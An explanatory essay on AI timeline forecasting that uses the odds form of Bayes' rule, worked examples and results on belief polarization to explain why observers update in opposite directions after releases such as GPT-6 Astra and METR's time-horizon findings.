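# Why observers update in opposite directions from the same AI release

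## Timelines, releases and Bayes' rule

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model impressive but no proof of AGI, and suspected that it would run into plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

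Disagreements about an AI release are part of a longer dispute about AI timelines. A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when transformative AI, or another named milestone such as AGI, will arrive. Transformative AI changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, while AGI usually means an AI system as intelligent as a human. A release is the publication of a new AI system or of a result obtained with one. After a major release, many people revise their timelines, sometimes in opposite directions.

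Marcus and Brockman gave opposing verdicts, but Marcus did not say that Astra had lengthened his own timeline, so their disagreement does not show that they revised their timelines in opposite directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some people did lengthen their timelines, according to *notes and updates on gpt 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes the first mood online as mostly disappointment, but argues that a modest step up from GPT-4 did not mean progress had stalled. In *GPT-5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Washington was quickly concluding, from models he considered obviously good, that AGI was no longer a worry.

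### Dating a milestone

Some of the disagreement about timelines disappears once people say what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) points out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked only for an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Two people could agree on every fact about these models and still give different dates for AGI.

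Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that regularly publishes timeline estimates, mostly use narrower milestones. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A much later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Which milestone to use depends partly on what the date is for. Someone planning a career or a law wants to know when the world will have changed so much that the plan no longer makes sense, which is hard to define sharply. A forecast that others can score needs an event they can check, even if that event matters less.

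Whatever the milestone, a timeline is a spread of probability over years, and a single date hides most of it. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave a distribution for the arrival of Automated Coder, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
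| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree on the earliest plausible date, but their medians are a little over two years apart and their late tails differ by decades.

Evidence is easier to reason about if we reduce such a curve to two hypotheses separated by a cut-off date. "Short timelines" is the hypothesis that the milestone arrives before that date, and "long timelines" is the hypothesis that it arrives later or never. With a cut-off of January 2030, Lifland's probability for short timelines is 50%, Halstead's is somewhat higher and Kokotajlo's is just under 90%. This simplification loses detail, because "long" covers both 2031 and 2070, and a forecaster who moves probability from 2027 to 2029 appears not to have changed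 her mind.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It combines the prior, which is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, with the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. People often confuse the likelihood with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which is what the rule calculates.

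Write S for short timelines, L for long timelines and E for the evidence. The rule for each hypothesis is

P(S|E) = P(S) × P(E|S) / P(E)  and  P(L|E) = P(L) × P(E|L) / P(E).

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves the odds form:

P(S|E) / P(L|E) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [P(E|S) / P(E|L)]

or, in words,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

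The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under short timelines divided by its probability under long ones. A ratio above 1 favours short timelines, and a ratio below 1 favours long ones. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds, however striking it is. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose one observer gives short timelines a probability of 60% and another gives them 20%. A new model appears, and both think that a model this good had a 40% chance of appearing by now if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The first observer starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, which double to 3, a probability of 75%. The second starts with odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, which double to 0.5, a probability of about 33%. Both have moved towards short timelines, but the first still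 thinks them likely and the second still thinks them unlikely. Although they agree about what the model shows, the gap between them has widened slightly, from 40 percentage points to almost 42.

Since P(E) drops out, surprise alone does not determine which way an observer should move. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this meant an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Even under their most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, the chance of that had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo had previously put 50% on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. To take invented figures, if the speed-up had a 6% chance given that milestone before 2029 and a 1% chance otherwise, its overall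 chance would be 3.5%, which fits the published forecast. The likelihood ratio would then be 6, and his 50% would rise to 86%. If the two likelihoods had instead been 3% and 4%, the speed-up would have been just as surprising, but his 50% would have fallen slightly. All the forecasters in fact moved towards short timelines, and they now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

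One can also run the rule backwards to find the likelihood ratio that a stated revision implies. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the probability of fully automated AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The odds fell from 0.33 to 0.18, a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. For the start of 2033, the probability fell only from 50% to 45%, a ratio of about 0.82. The evidence was the same for both dates. The reasoning behind the figures was that the year had brought none of the very large jumps that a 2029 date seemed to need, but had given some reason to expect fairly fast progress to continue, which counts in favour of 2033. GPT-5 itself played a small part. The author explained in a reply to a reader on Redwood Research's blog that the release was mainly an occasion to write up the year's changes.

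Later releases moved the same author's estimate back. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, but this was only a small update by itself because some models are bound to be large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat expectations again. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios from successive releases multiply, as long as each ratio accounts for what the earlier releases already showed.

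The likelihood of a result under "long" timelines is an average over all the years that "long" covers, weighted by the probability each person gives to each year. Two people might agree that a result has a 60% chance if timelines are short, a 40% chance if the milestone comes in the 2030s and a 10% chance if it comes later. If the first puts all her long-timeline probability in the 2030s, her likelihood ratio for short over long timelines is 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the second splits hers evenly between the 2030s and later, her likelihood for "long" is 25% and her ratio is 2.4. Their ratios differ even though they agree about every period, so the line between a prior and a likelihood depends partly on how finely one divides the hypotheses.

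### What a release contains

The evidence E from a release consists of several facts, and the headline score is only the most widely reported one. For example, ARC Prize published two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 in ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 in a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

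Of all the parts of a release, cost bears most directly on economic effect, since a system may be able to do a task only at a price nobody would pay. Cost also divided readers of the ARC-AGI score that OpenAI's o3 achieved in December 2024. Astra's better result was also the cheaper one, contrary to the usual trade-off between cost and score. Within the standard harness, more reasoning effort generally lowered the cost because the model finished games in fewer actions.

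The best result from many attempts is weaker evidence than success on a single attempt. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and 99.9% is its best result in the second harness. The effort level made little difference there, since nearby settings scored above 98%, but in the standard harness Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Training on similar tasks also weakens the evidence. If a developer has trained a model on problems much like those in the test, a high score is likely whether timelines are short or long, so the likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

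People also help a model through the tools and software they build around it, called a harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, noted that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the standard one. The widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was unfair because Sol had run in the standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large jump. The second harness let Astra keep its own earlier reasoning, which is little help compared with being given hints, so "not the model" in the title is an overstatement.

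Failures tend to come out later than successes, if they come out at all. On release day, Marcus and the AI researcher Toby Walsh could only predict them. Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Who reports a result also affects how far to trust it and how much may be missing. ARC Prize ran its own tests, published both scores and said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Jensen Huang, who declared that AGI had arrived, heads Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI. Marcus complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had an early look at the model. Constantin reported that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch.

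Observers may update on different parts of the same release. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio for a score and a further detail together is the ratio for the score multiplied by the ratio for the detail, given the score. Suppose a high score is three times as probable under short timelines as under long ones, but a sharp drop in a plainer set-up is, given that score, half as probable under short timelines as under long ones. Someone who reads only the headline will use a ratio of 3, while someone who also learns of the drop will use 1.5. If the drop were only a sixth as probable under short timelines, the second reader's ratio would be 0.5, and the two would update in opposite directions despite having the same priors and agreeing on every likelihood. They would differ only in the evidence they had seen, so the first reader could reach the second's conclusion by reading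 further.

### Priors or likelihoods

When both sides know the details and still disagree, the odds form of Bayes' rule allows two sources of disagreement, their priors and their likelihoods. According to one common explanation, timeline disputes last because people disagree about likelihoods rather than priors. If they agreed about likelihoods, the argument goes, their estimates would converge as evidence accumulated. On this view, the typical parties to a long-running dispute would be one person who uses a likelihood ratio of 2 and another who uses 1 or one half, rather than the observers at 60% and 20% who both use 2.

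The argument over METR's findings roughly follows this pattern. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described many people re-evaluating their timelines in response, and many sceptics as well. Karthik Tadepalli was among the sceptics in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), though he had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. He accepts them as evidence that AI is automating AI research, but denies that they bear on the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches top experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines expect that step to be slow because data from other fields are hard to collect. In terms of likelihoods, he thinks METR would have found much the same thing whether the step is easy or hard. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step as one more milestone of AI research, so its forecasters expect faster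 research to bring that milestone closer too.

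## Opposite updates that different priors can produce

People make a parallel update on a release if they all move towards short timelines or all move towards long ones. Two people make opposite updates if one person's probability for a hypothesis rises and the other's falls. Opposite updates are a convergence if the two probabilities move towards each other, and a divergence if they move apart. The gap between two people can also widen when they move in the same direction, as it did slightly for the observers at 60% and 20% in the earlier example, who made a parallel update.

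### Two hypotheses

If there are only two hypotheses, people who agree about the likelihoods cannot make opposite updates. The proof takes two lines. Let r be the likelihood ratio P(E|S) / P(E|L) that they share. Then for each person

posterior odds = prior odds × r,

so everyone's odds on short timelines rise if r is above 1, fall if it is below 1 and stay the same if it is exactly 1.

The prior affects only how far a person moves. With a likelihood ratio of 2, someone at 5% goes to about 10%, someone at 50% to 67% and someone at 95% to 97%. Only people who were already certain, at 0% or 100%, stay where they are.

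Two sensible people with different priors can agree about what a release shows and still move their timelines in opposite directions. The proof that they must move in the same direction holds only for two hypotheses, and a timeline covers many possible years.

### A range of years

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, are predicting whether the milestone will come by 2028, from 2029 to 2035, or later (or never). Ada expects it soon and Ben expects it late. A new system is then released that is good but not astonishing. Both agree that such a system had a 30% chance of appearing by now if the milestone comes by 2028, 60% if it comes from 2029 to 2035, and 10% if it comes later or never.

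| | By 2028 | 2029–2035 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared likelihood | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Ada before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ada after | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| Ben before | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Ben after | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Ada's new probabilities are found by multiplying each of her priors by the likelihood for the same period, which gives 0.18, 0.18 and 0.01, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.37. Ben's products are 0.03, 0.18 and 0.06, and their sum is 0.27. Each sum is that person's P(E), the probability they gave the evidence beforehand. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a period exactly when the likelihood for that period is higher than P(E). The likelihood for "by 2028" is 0.3, which is below Ada's 0.37 and above Ben's 0.27, so her probability falls and his rises.

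The odds form gives the same answer. For Ada, "not by 2028" mostly means 2029 to 2035, which would make the evidence likely, so her likelihood ratio for "by 2028" against everything else is 0.63. For Ben, it mostly means after 2035, which would make the evidence unlikely, so his ratio is about 1.13. The evidence fits a middle pace best, so it moves both forecasts towards the middle.

Ben's rise is only one percentage point, too small to notice in practice. A more extreme sceptic, with 2% on "by 2028", 8% on the middle period and 90% on "later", would double their probability of "by 2028" to about 4%. Whether Ada and Ben update in opposite directions also depends on the date. They do for 2028, but Ada's probability that the milestone comes by 2035 rises from 90% to 97%, and Ben's from 40% to 78%.

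Different priors can produce opposite updates only when the evidence fits dates in the middle of the range unusually well or unusually badly. If a result is steadily less probable the later the milestone comes, then for any cut-off date the average likelihood is higher for the earlier years than for the later ones, however a person weights each year. Everyone therefore becomes more confident that the milestone will come before the cut-off. If two people agree that a release is evidence of this kind, their priors can't explain why they updated in opposite directions.

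### METR's time horizons

A similar real case followed a paper METR published in March 2025. METR measured the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, reaching about 50 minutes with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the trend held, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Soon afterwards, in a preliminary test, METR measured a horizon of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, which was above the trend. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's authors, guessed that horizons would now double every three to four months on well-defined tasks but still every seven months on more realistic ones.

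Many readers took METR's paper as confirmation that AGI was coming within five years. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, published on the forum LessWrong that spring, argued that the paper was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The tasks were tidy and came largely from software engineering. Task lengths were based on the times of outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on a sample of METR's everyday work because they did not know its context. Adjusting for this and requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay the projected date by over three years.

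A commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, objected that the paper also gave a reason for shorter timelines. He appealed to the conservation of expected evidence. Under this principle, a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. A person who would have lengthened her timelines on learning that month-long tasks were 20 years away should therefore shorten them, relatively speaking, on learning that they are five years away. Someone who had expected an even faster trend could reasonably lengthen hers. The commenter added that he would have lengthened his own timelines if his median had been 2027.

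Another commenter illustrated this with numbers. The commenter was almost certainly Eli Lifland, since the comment mentions "my timelines model" and refers to Daniel Kokotajlo and Greenblatt in the third person. The commenter thought that Kokotajlo, who had put 50% on AGI by 2027, was right to go a bit lower, that someone at 20–25%, like the commenter, would stay about the same, and that anyone at 10% or less should probably go up. The invented figures above happen to give a similar turning point. A forecaster with 25% on "by 2028", 30% on the middle period and 45% on "later" would not change her figure for 2028.

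The comment is mostly advice, and people's actual updates were less tidy. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before METR published. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, and METR's graph moved him only slightly further. The sceptical post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* denied that extrapolating trends justified timelines shorter than 2030, but counted METR's result among the few things that had shortened its author's own timelines. A note added in 2026 concedes that the post seems to have been wrong.

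### How the forecasters moved afterwards

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published enough dates for others to follow their views over several years. The AI Futures Project gives these medians for AGI, by which the two now mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
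| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between January 2024 and April 2025, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians moved in opposite directions, and the gap between them shrank from eleven years to three. Shared evidence was only part of the cause. Lifland cites AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, that were higher than he would have guessed. He also thinks one earlier change came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines, and he partly persuaded Kokotajlo. People who talk to each other often converge even when a release gives them no reason to.

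From April 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved in parallel, first later and then earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for its Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. The group had previously estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one.

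Lifland and colleagues published even earlier medians in August, but those forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The previous forecasts had no such clear condition, so the medians may have changed partly because the question did.

METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI progress then moved all of the forecasters sharply towards short timelines. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast scenario that the group had published in April 2025. Even a straight-line projection of the recent pace put a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty about its parameters. They now give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That range includes the 50% for AGI by 2027 that Kokotajlo lowered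 in early 2025, though lowering it was reasonable given what he knew then. METR's finding fitted the fastest futures best, so it gave people with different priors no reason to move in opposite directions.

### The limit on divergence

So far, shared likelihoods have produced only convergence. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, proved a limit on how far they can drive people's beliefs apart. Their result uses first-order stochastic dominance, a way of ordering probability distributions. One distribution of arrival dates dominates another if, for every cut-off date, it gives arrival by that date a probability no higher than the other does. The dominating distribution is therefore later as a whole. Comparing medians, or probabilities at a single cut-off, can't establish dominance because the two cumulative probability curves may cross.

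The theorem applies to two people who use Bayes' rule on a finite scale, agree about the likelihoods and regard the same outcomes as possible. No evidence can move the earlier of their two distributions earlier as a whole while moving the later one later as a whole.

To see why, suppose Ada's whole distribution has moved earlier. Her probability for the first period has not fallen and her probability for the last has not risen, so the likelihood for the first period is at least her P(E) and the likelihood for the last is at most her P(E). The evidence is therefore at least as probable in the first period as in the last. If Ben's whole distribution has moved later, the same reasoning shows that the evidence is at least as probable in the last period as in the first. Both can be true only if the two likelihoods are equal to each other and to both people's P(E). In that case, neither person's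 probability for the first period has changed. The same argument then applies to the second period and to each later one in turn, so neither distribution has moved.

The proof does not depend on who started with the earlier dates, so it also rules out whole distributions converging. In the three-period example, Ben's whole distribution moved earlier, but Ada's changed shape. Her probability for dates before 2028 fell, while her total probability for all dates before 2035 rose.

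Two people who agree on what a release shows can still update in opposite directions about a single cut-off date. Suppose the likelihoods are still 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Dina thinks that AI will either succeed very soon or meet a long delay, and gives the three periods 50%, 10% and 40%. Emil expects steady progress and gives them 30%, 60% and 10%. After the release, Dina's probability for "by 2028" rises from 50% to 60% because a long delay now looks much less likely to her. Emil's falls from 30% to 20% because the release favours the middle period, which he already thought most likely. Someone who asked only about 2028 would see polarisation, even though both forecasters became more confident that AI will succeed by 2035.

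Average dates can also move apart. Suppose Ada and Ben return to their original priors and treat the three periods as arrival in 2028, 2034 or 2040. A new result has a 40% chance of occurring if the milestone comes in 2028 or 2040, but only a 10% chance if it comes in 2034. Ada's mean date moves from 2031 to early 2030, and Ben's from 2037 to late 2037. Yet they have moved the same way at each cut-off, since both now give more probability to arrival in 2028 and less to arrival by 2034. Baliga and colleagues say that in some early examples of polarisation in economics, means or medians moved apart in this way but the distributions as a whole did not. Forecasters therefore need to publish more than one number so that others can tell which kind of disagreement they have. A mean is an especially poor choice for a timeline, because it has no finite value if there is any chance that the milestone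 never comes.

The limit holds on one scale, such as a list of dates. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) shows that people can update in opposite directions when they have beliefs about two questions at once. In his example, the questions concern economic and immigration policy. One person gives the liberal answer a 5/8 chance of being right on each question, and another gives it 3/8. They then learn that either both liberal answers are right or both conservative ones are. This evidence is equally probable whichever side is right, but the first person rises to 3/4 on each question and the second falls to 1/4. The first person had given a 3/8 chance to both liberal answers being right and a 1/8 chance to both conservative ones, so ruling out the mixed cases leaves odds of three to one.

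Danenberg also proves that, even then, the two people's distributions over all the combinations of answers cannot move apart in the sense of stochastic dominance. He regards the question as open for a continuous scale, but a forecaster who works in months or years, with a last category for "later or never", is using a finite one. His example matters for timelines because a forecast usually depends on further questions, such as how fast costs will fall, and people with different beliefs about those questions can have different likelihood ratios for the same release.

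Observers can also get around the limit if they don't follow Bayes' rule. Baliga and colleagues consider people who are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the probabilities. Such a person has to predict whether a hypothesis is false (0) or true (1), and her penalty is the square of her error. A prediction of one half carries the same penalty either way, so it works as insurance. She plans in advance what to predict after each possible signal, but the value of that insurance changes once the signal arrives. To keep to her plan, she has to adjust her beliefs either more or less than Bayes' rule requires.

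In this model, a neutral signal, equally probable whether the hypothesis is true or false, can make people who are already nearly certain on either side even more certain. The most extreme signal in either direction still moves everyone the same way. The divergence comes from a wish to hedge, so it gives an onlooker no reason to think that either side learned anything about the hypothesis from the neutral signal.

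### Updates about different hypotheses

Many updates that appear opposite are about different things, sometimes because people summarise a forecast in different ways. When the AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that its forecasters had moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but some of the articles compared the group's old modal year, the single most likely one, with a new figure produced by setting the model's parameters to their medians. That figure also used Lifland's parameters, not Kokotajlo's, so part of the reported change came from comparing different statistics and different people's forecasts.

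Which forecaster seems to have shorter timelines can also depend on the milestone. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, apparently Greenblatt, said his timelines were close to Lifland's overall, but that he expected Automated Coder earlier and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything later. Readers could describe him as more bullish or more cautious than Lifland, depending on which date they quoted.

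Reactions to GPT-5 in August 2025 differed more in subject. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lowered his probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development, steeply for 2029 and slightly for 2033. He had thought it plausible that models would complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025, but METR's time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. The horizon would have to double every 96 days for models to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and he expected it to double about every 170 days.

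This was again evidence of a middle pace. Steady progress supported a 2033 date, but for Greenblatt the absence of very fast progress outweighed that support. Someone who had first expected AI to level off shortly after GPT-4 could have agreed with all his likelihoods and still made a genuine opposite update, raising their probability of a 2033 date while he lowered his.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, because firms have to build products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions and laws have to adapt. Interest in their essay making this argument surged after GPT-5. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called the surge strange, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They wrote that a disappointing model should not win anyone over to their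 view, and that a breakthrough the next day should not put anyone off it. In Bayesian terms, they gave GPT-5 a likelihood ratio of about 1 for slow against fast diffusion. A person could accept both this ratio and Greenblatt's ratio of about one half for automated AI research by 2029, because they concern different questions.

Their argument defends the thesis about diffusion better than it defends a timeline for transformative AI, which also depends on capabilities. Suppose someone is 70% confident that diffusion is slow. She thinks transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 if diffusion is slow, however good the next model is, and a 40% chance if diffusion is fast. Her overall probability is 19%. A breakthrough then raises the 40% to 60% but gives her no evidence about diffusion. She is still 70% confident in the thesis, but her overall probability rises to 25%. It would have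 stayed the same only if she had been certain that diffusion is slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities could test their view. While working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, they were planning to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for capability thresholds that matter in the real world. They think reaching these thresholds is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, and they expect their claims about non-technical barriers to come under much more strain once AI agents pass them. The speed at which businesses and institutions change after that point would count for or against the thesis, and nobody can determine it from a model's scores on release day.

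## How background assumptions reverse what a release shows

People can update in opposite directions even with only two hypotheses if they hold different beliefs about a third thing that affects the evidence. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with a chess game. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white has the stronger position. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is, because Alice believes Smith is playing white and Bob believes Smith is playing black.

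Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better player has the stronger position 80% of the time. If Alice is 90% sure that Smith is white, she should give the board a 74% chance of favouring white if Smith is better and a 26% chance if Jones is. A board that favours white therefore gives her a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favour of Smith being better. For Bob, who is 90% sure that Smith is black, the ratio is about 0.35. Neither has reasoned badly, though one of them is wrong about the colours.

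Alice's belief about the colours is a background assumption. In a dispute about AI, a background assumption is a belief that affects what a release shows but is not about the timeline itself.

### Which situations allow opposite updates

Jern, Chang and Kemp worked out when people can update in opposite directions from the same evidence. They drew each situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it. They assumed that people agree on the arrows and the conditional probabilities they represent, and differ only in the probabilities they give the roots, which are the variables with no arrows pointing to them. Each network contained a true-or-false hypothesis, the evidence, and at most one other variable, and no variable depended on the evidence.

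In five of these networks, every path of arrows from a root to the evidence passes through the hypothesis, and people can update only in the same direction. In the other three, at least one path bypasses the hypothesis, and people can update in opposite directions.

A short derivation explains why. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper, show that two people A and B make opposite updates exactly when

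[P_A(E|S) − P_A(E|L)] × [P_B(E|S) − P_B(E|L)] < 0.

Each bracket is positive if the evidence favours short timelines for that person and negative if it favours long ones. If every path runs through the hypothesis, a person's other beliefs don't affect the likelihoods once the hypothesis is fixed. The two brackets are then equal, so their product is a square and can't be negative.

Suppose investment in chips affected a test score only by bringing transformative AI nearer. However much two people disagreed about investment, and therefore about timelines, they would still have to update in the same direction when they saw the score. They could update in opposite directions if investment also let developers buy a higher score without bringing transformative AI nearer.

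The arrows show how probabilities depend on each other, and they don't have to run from earlier events to later ones. A score today, next year's prices and an arrival date in 2030 all reflect facts that are already true, such as how wasteful present methods are, even though the prices and the arrival date can't influence the score.

The three networks that allow opposite updates differ in what the extra variable affects. In the chess example, it affects only the evidence. In the second network, it affects both the hypothesis and the evidence, and the hypothesis also affects the evidence. In the third, it affects both, but the hypothesis doesn't directly affect the evidence. Ada and Ben's three-period forecast has this third structure, because the arrival date determines whether the milestone comes by 2028 and also affects how probable the release was.

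Jern and colleagues show that each network they studied allows either both kinds of opposite update, divergence and convergence, or neither. For these networks, then, it can't be true that divergence is always irrational but convergence can be rational, as psychologists have often held. In simulations for the earlier paper, they found divergence to be relatively common, although this doesn't indicate how often it occurs in real disputes. In a later experiment, people tended to update in the directions that the analysis predicts.

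### An expensive benchmark win

Suppose a developer wins a hard benchmark but has to spend an enormous sum on running the model. Two observers, Farah and George, disagree about whether the cost of such a result will soon fall. They agree, however, on how probable an expensive win was by now in each of four cases:

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Costs soon fall | 0.6 | 0.3 |
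| Costs stay high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The figures are invented but plausible. If timelines are short and costs soon fall, new abilities will tend to appear first as expensive demonstrations and become cheap later, so a result like this is likely. If timelines are long and costs soon fall, developers have the same reason to pay for demonstrations but fewer abilities to demonstrate, so the figure is half as high.

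Suppose costs stay high. If timelines are still short, transformative AI will have to come from methods that are already cheap enough for wide use. Those methods would probably have won the benchmark cheaply, so an expensive win is unlikely. If timelines are long, developers are probably near the limit of their methods and can raise scores only by buying more computation, so an expensive win is fairly likely.

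Farah gives falling costs a probability of 90% and George gives them 10%. Both treat costs as independent of timelines. To find her likelihood for each timeline, Farah averages the two figures in that column, weighting them by her beliefs about costs:

P(E|S) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55

P(E|L) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.31

Her likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.31, or about 1.77. George's likelihoods are 0.15 and 0.39, a ratio of about 0.38. If Farah began with 60% on short timelines and George with 20%, their probabilities change as follows:

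| Probability of short timelines | Farah | George |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 60% | 20% |
| After the expensive win | 73% | 9% |
| If costs then fall | 75% | 33% |
| If costs then stay high | 27% | 6% |

The release widens the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 64. News that costs have fallen narrows it to 42, the gap they would have had if they had agreed about costs from the start.

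George uses the same table throughout, so his rise from 9% to 33% does not reflect a change of mind about the benchmark. Before the release, he thought costs and timelines were independent, so news about costs would not have moved his timeline. After seeing an expensive win, he no longer treats them as independent. If costs fall, the win was probably an early demonstration, and if they stay high, it was probably a sign of limits. He ends up above his original 20% because of the win, which he had at first counted against short timelines.

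With these figures, anyone who thinks costs are more than 50% likely to fall should move towards short timelines, and anyone who thinks a fall is less likely than that should move towards long ones, whatever timeline they started with. If Farah and George had swapped their views about costs, the same release would have brought their estimates closer together, with hers falling from 60% to 37% and his rising from 20% to 31%.

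Few people treat costs and timelines as independent. Cheaper AI spreads through the economy more easily, so people who expect costs to fall have a reason to expect shorter timelines even before a release. Their expectations about costs would then affect both the prior and the likelihood ratio, and people like Farah, who has short timelines and is confident that costs will fall, would be more common than people with the opposite mixture.

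### Priors under another name

Farah and George accept the same four likelihoods, one for each combination of timeline and cost. Their likelihood ratios for short versus long timelines fall on opposite sides of 1 only because they have different priors about costs. They therefore disagree about likelihoods as well as priors if the hypotheses are "short" and "long", but only about priors if the hypotheses are the four combinations.

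A dispute about likelihoods can always be redescribed as a dispute about priors. Suppose two people have different likelihoods for a release and can give no reason for the difference. One can invent a variable, "her figures are the right ones", and have both accept her figures if it is true and his if it is false. They now disagree only about the prior probability of that variable. Nobody has learned anything, because there is no way to check whether the variable is true. "Priors" and "likelihoods" are then just two ways to describe the same disagreement.

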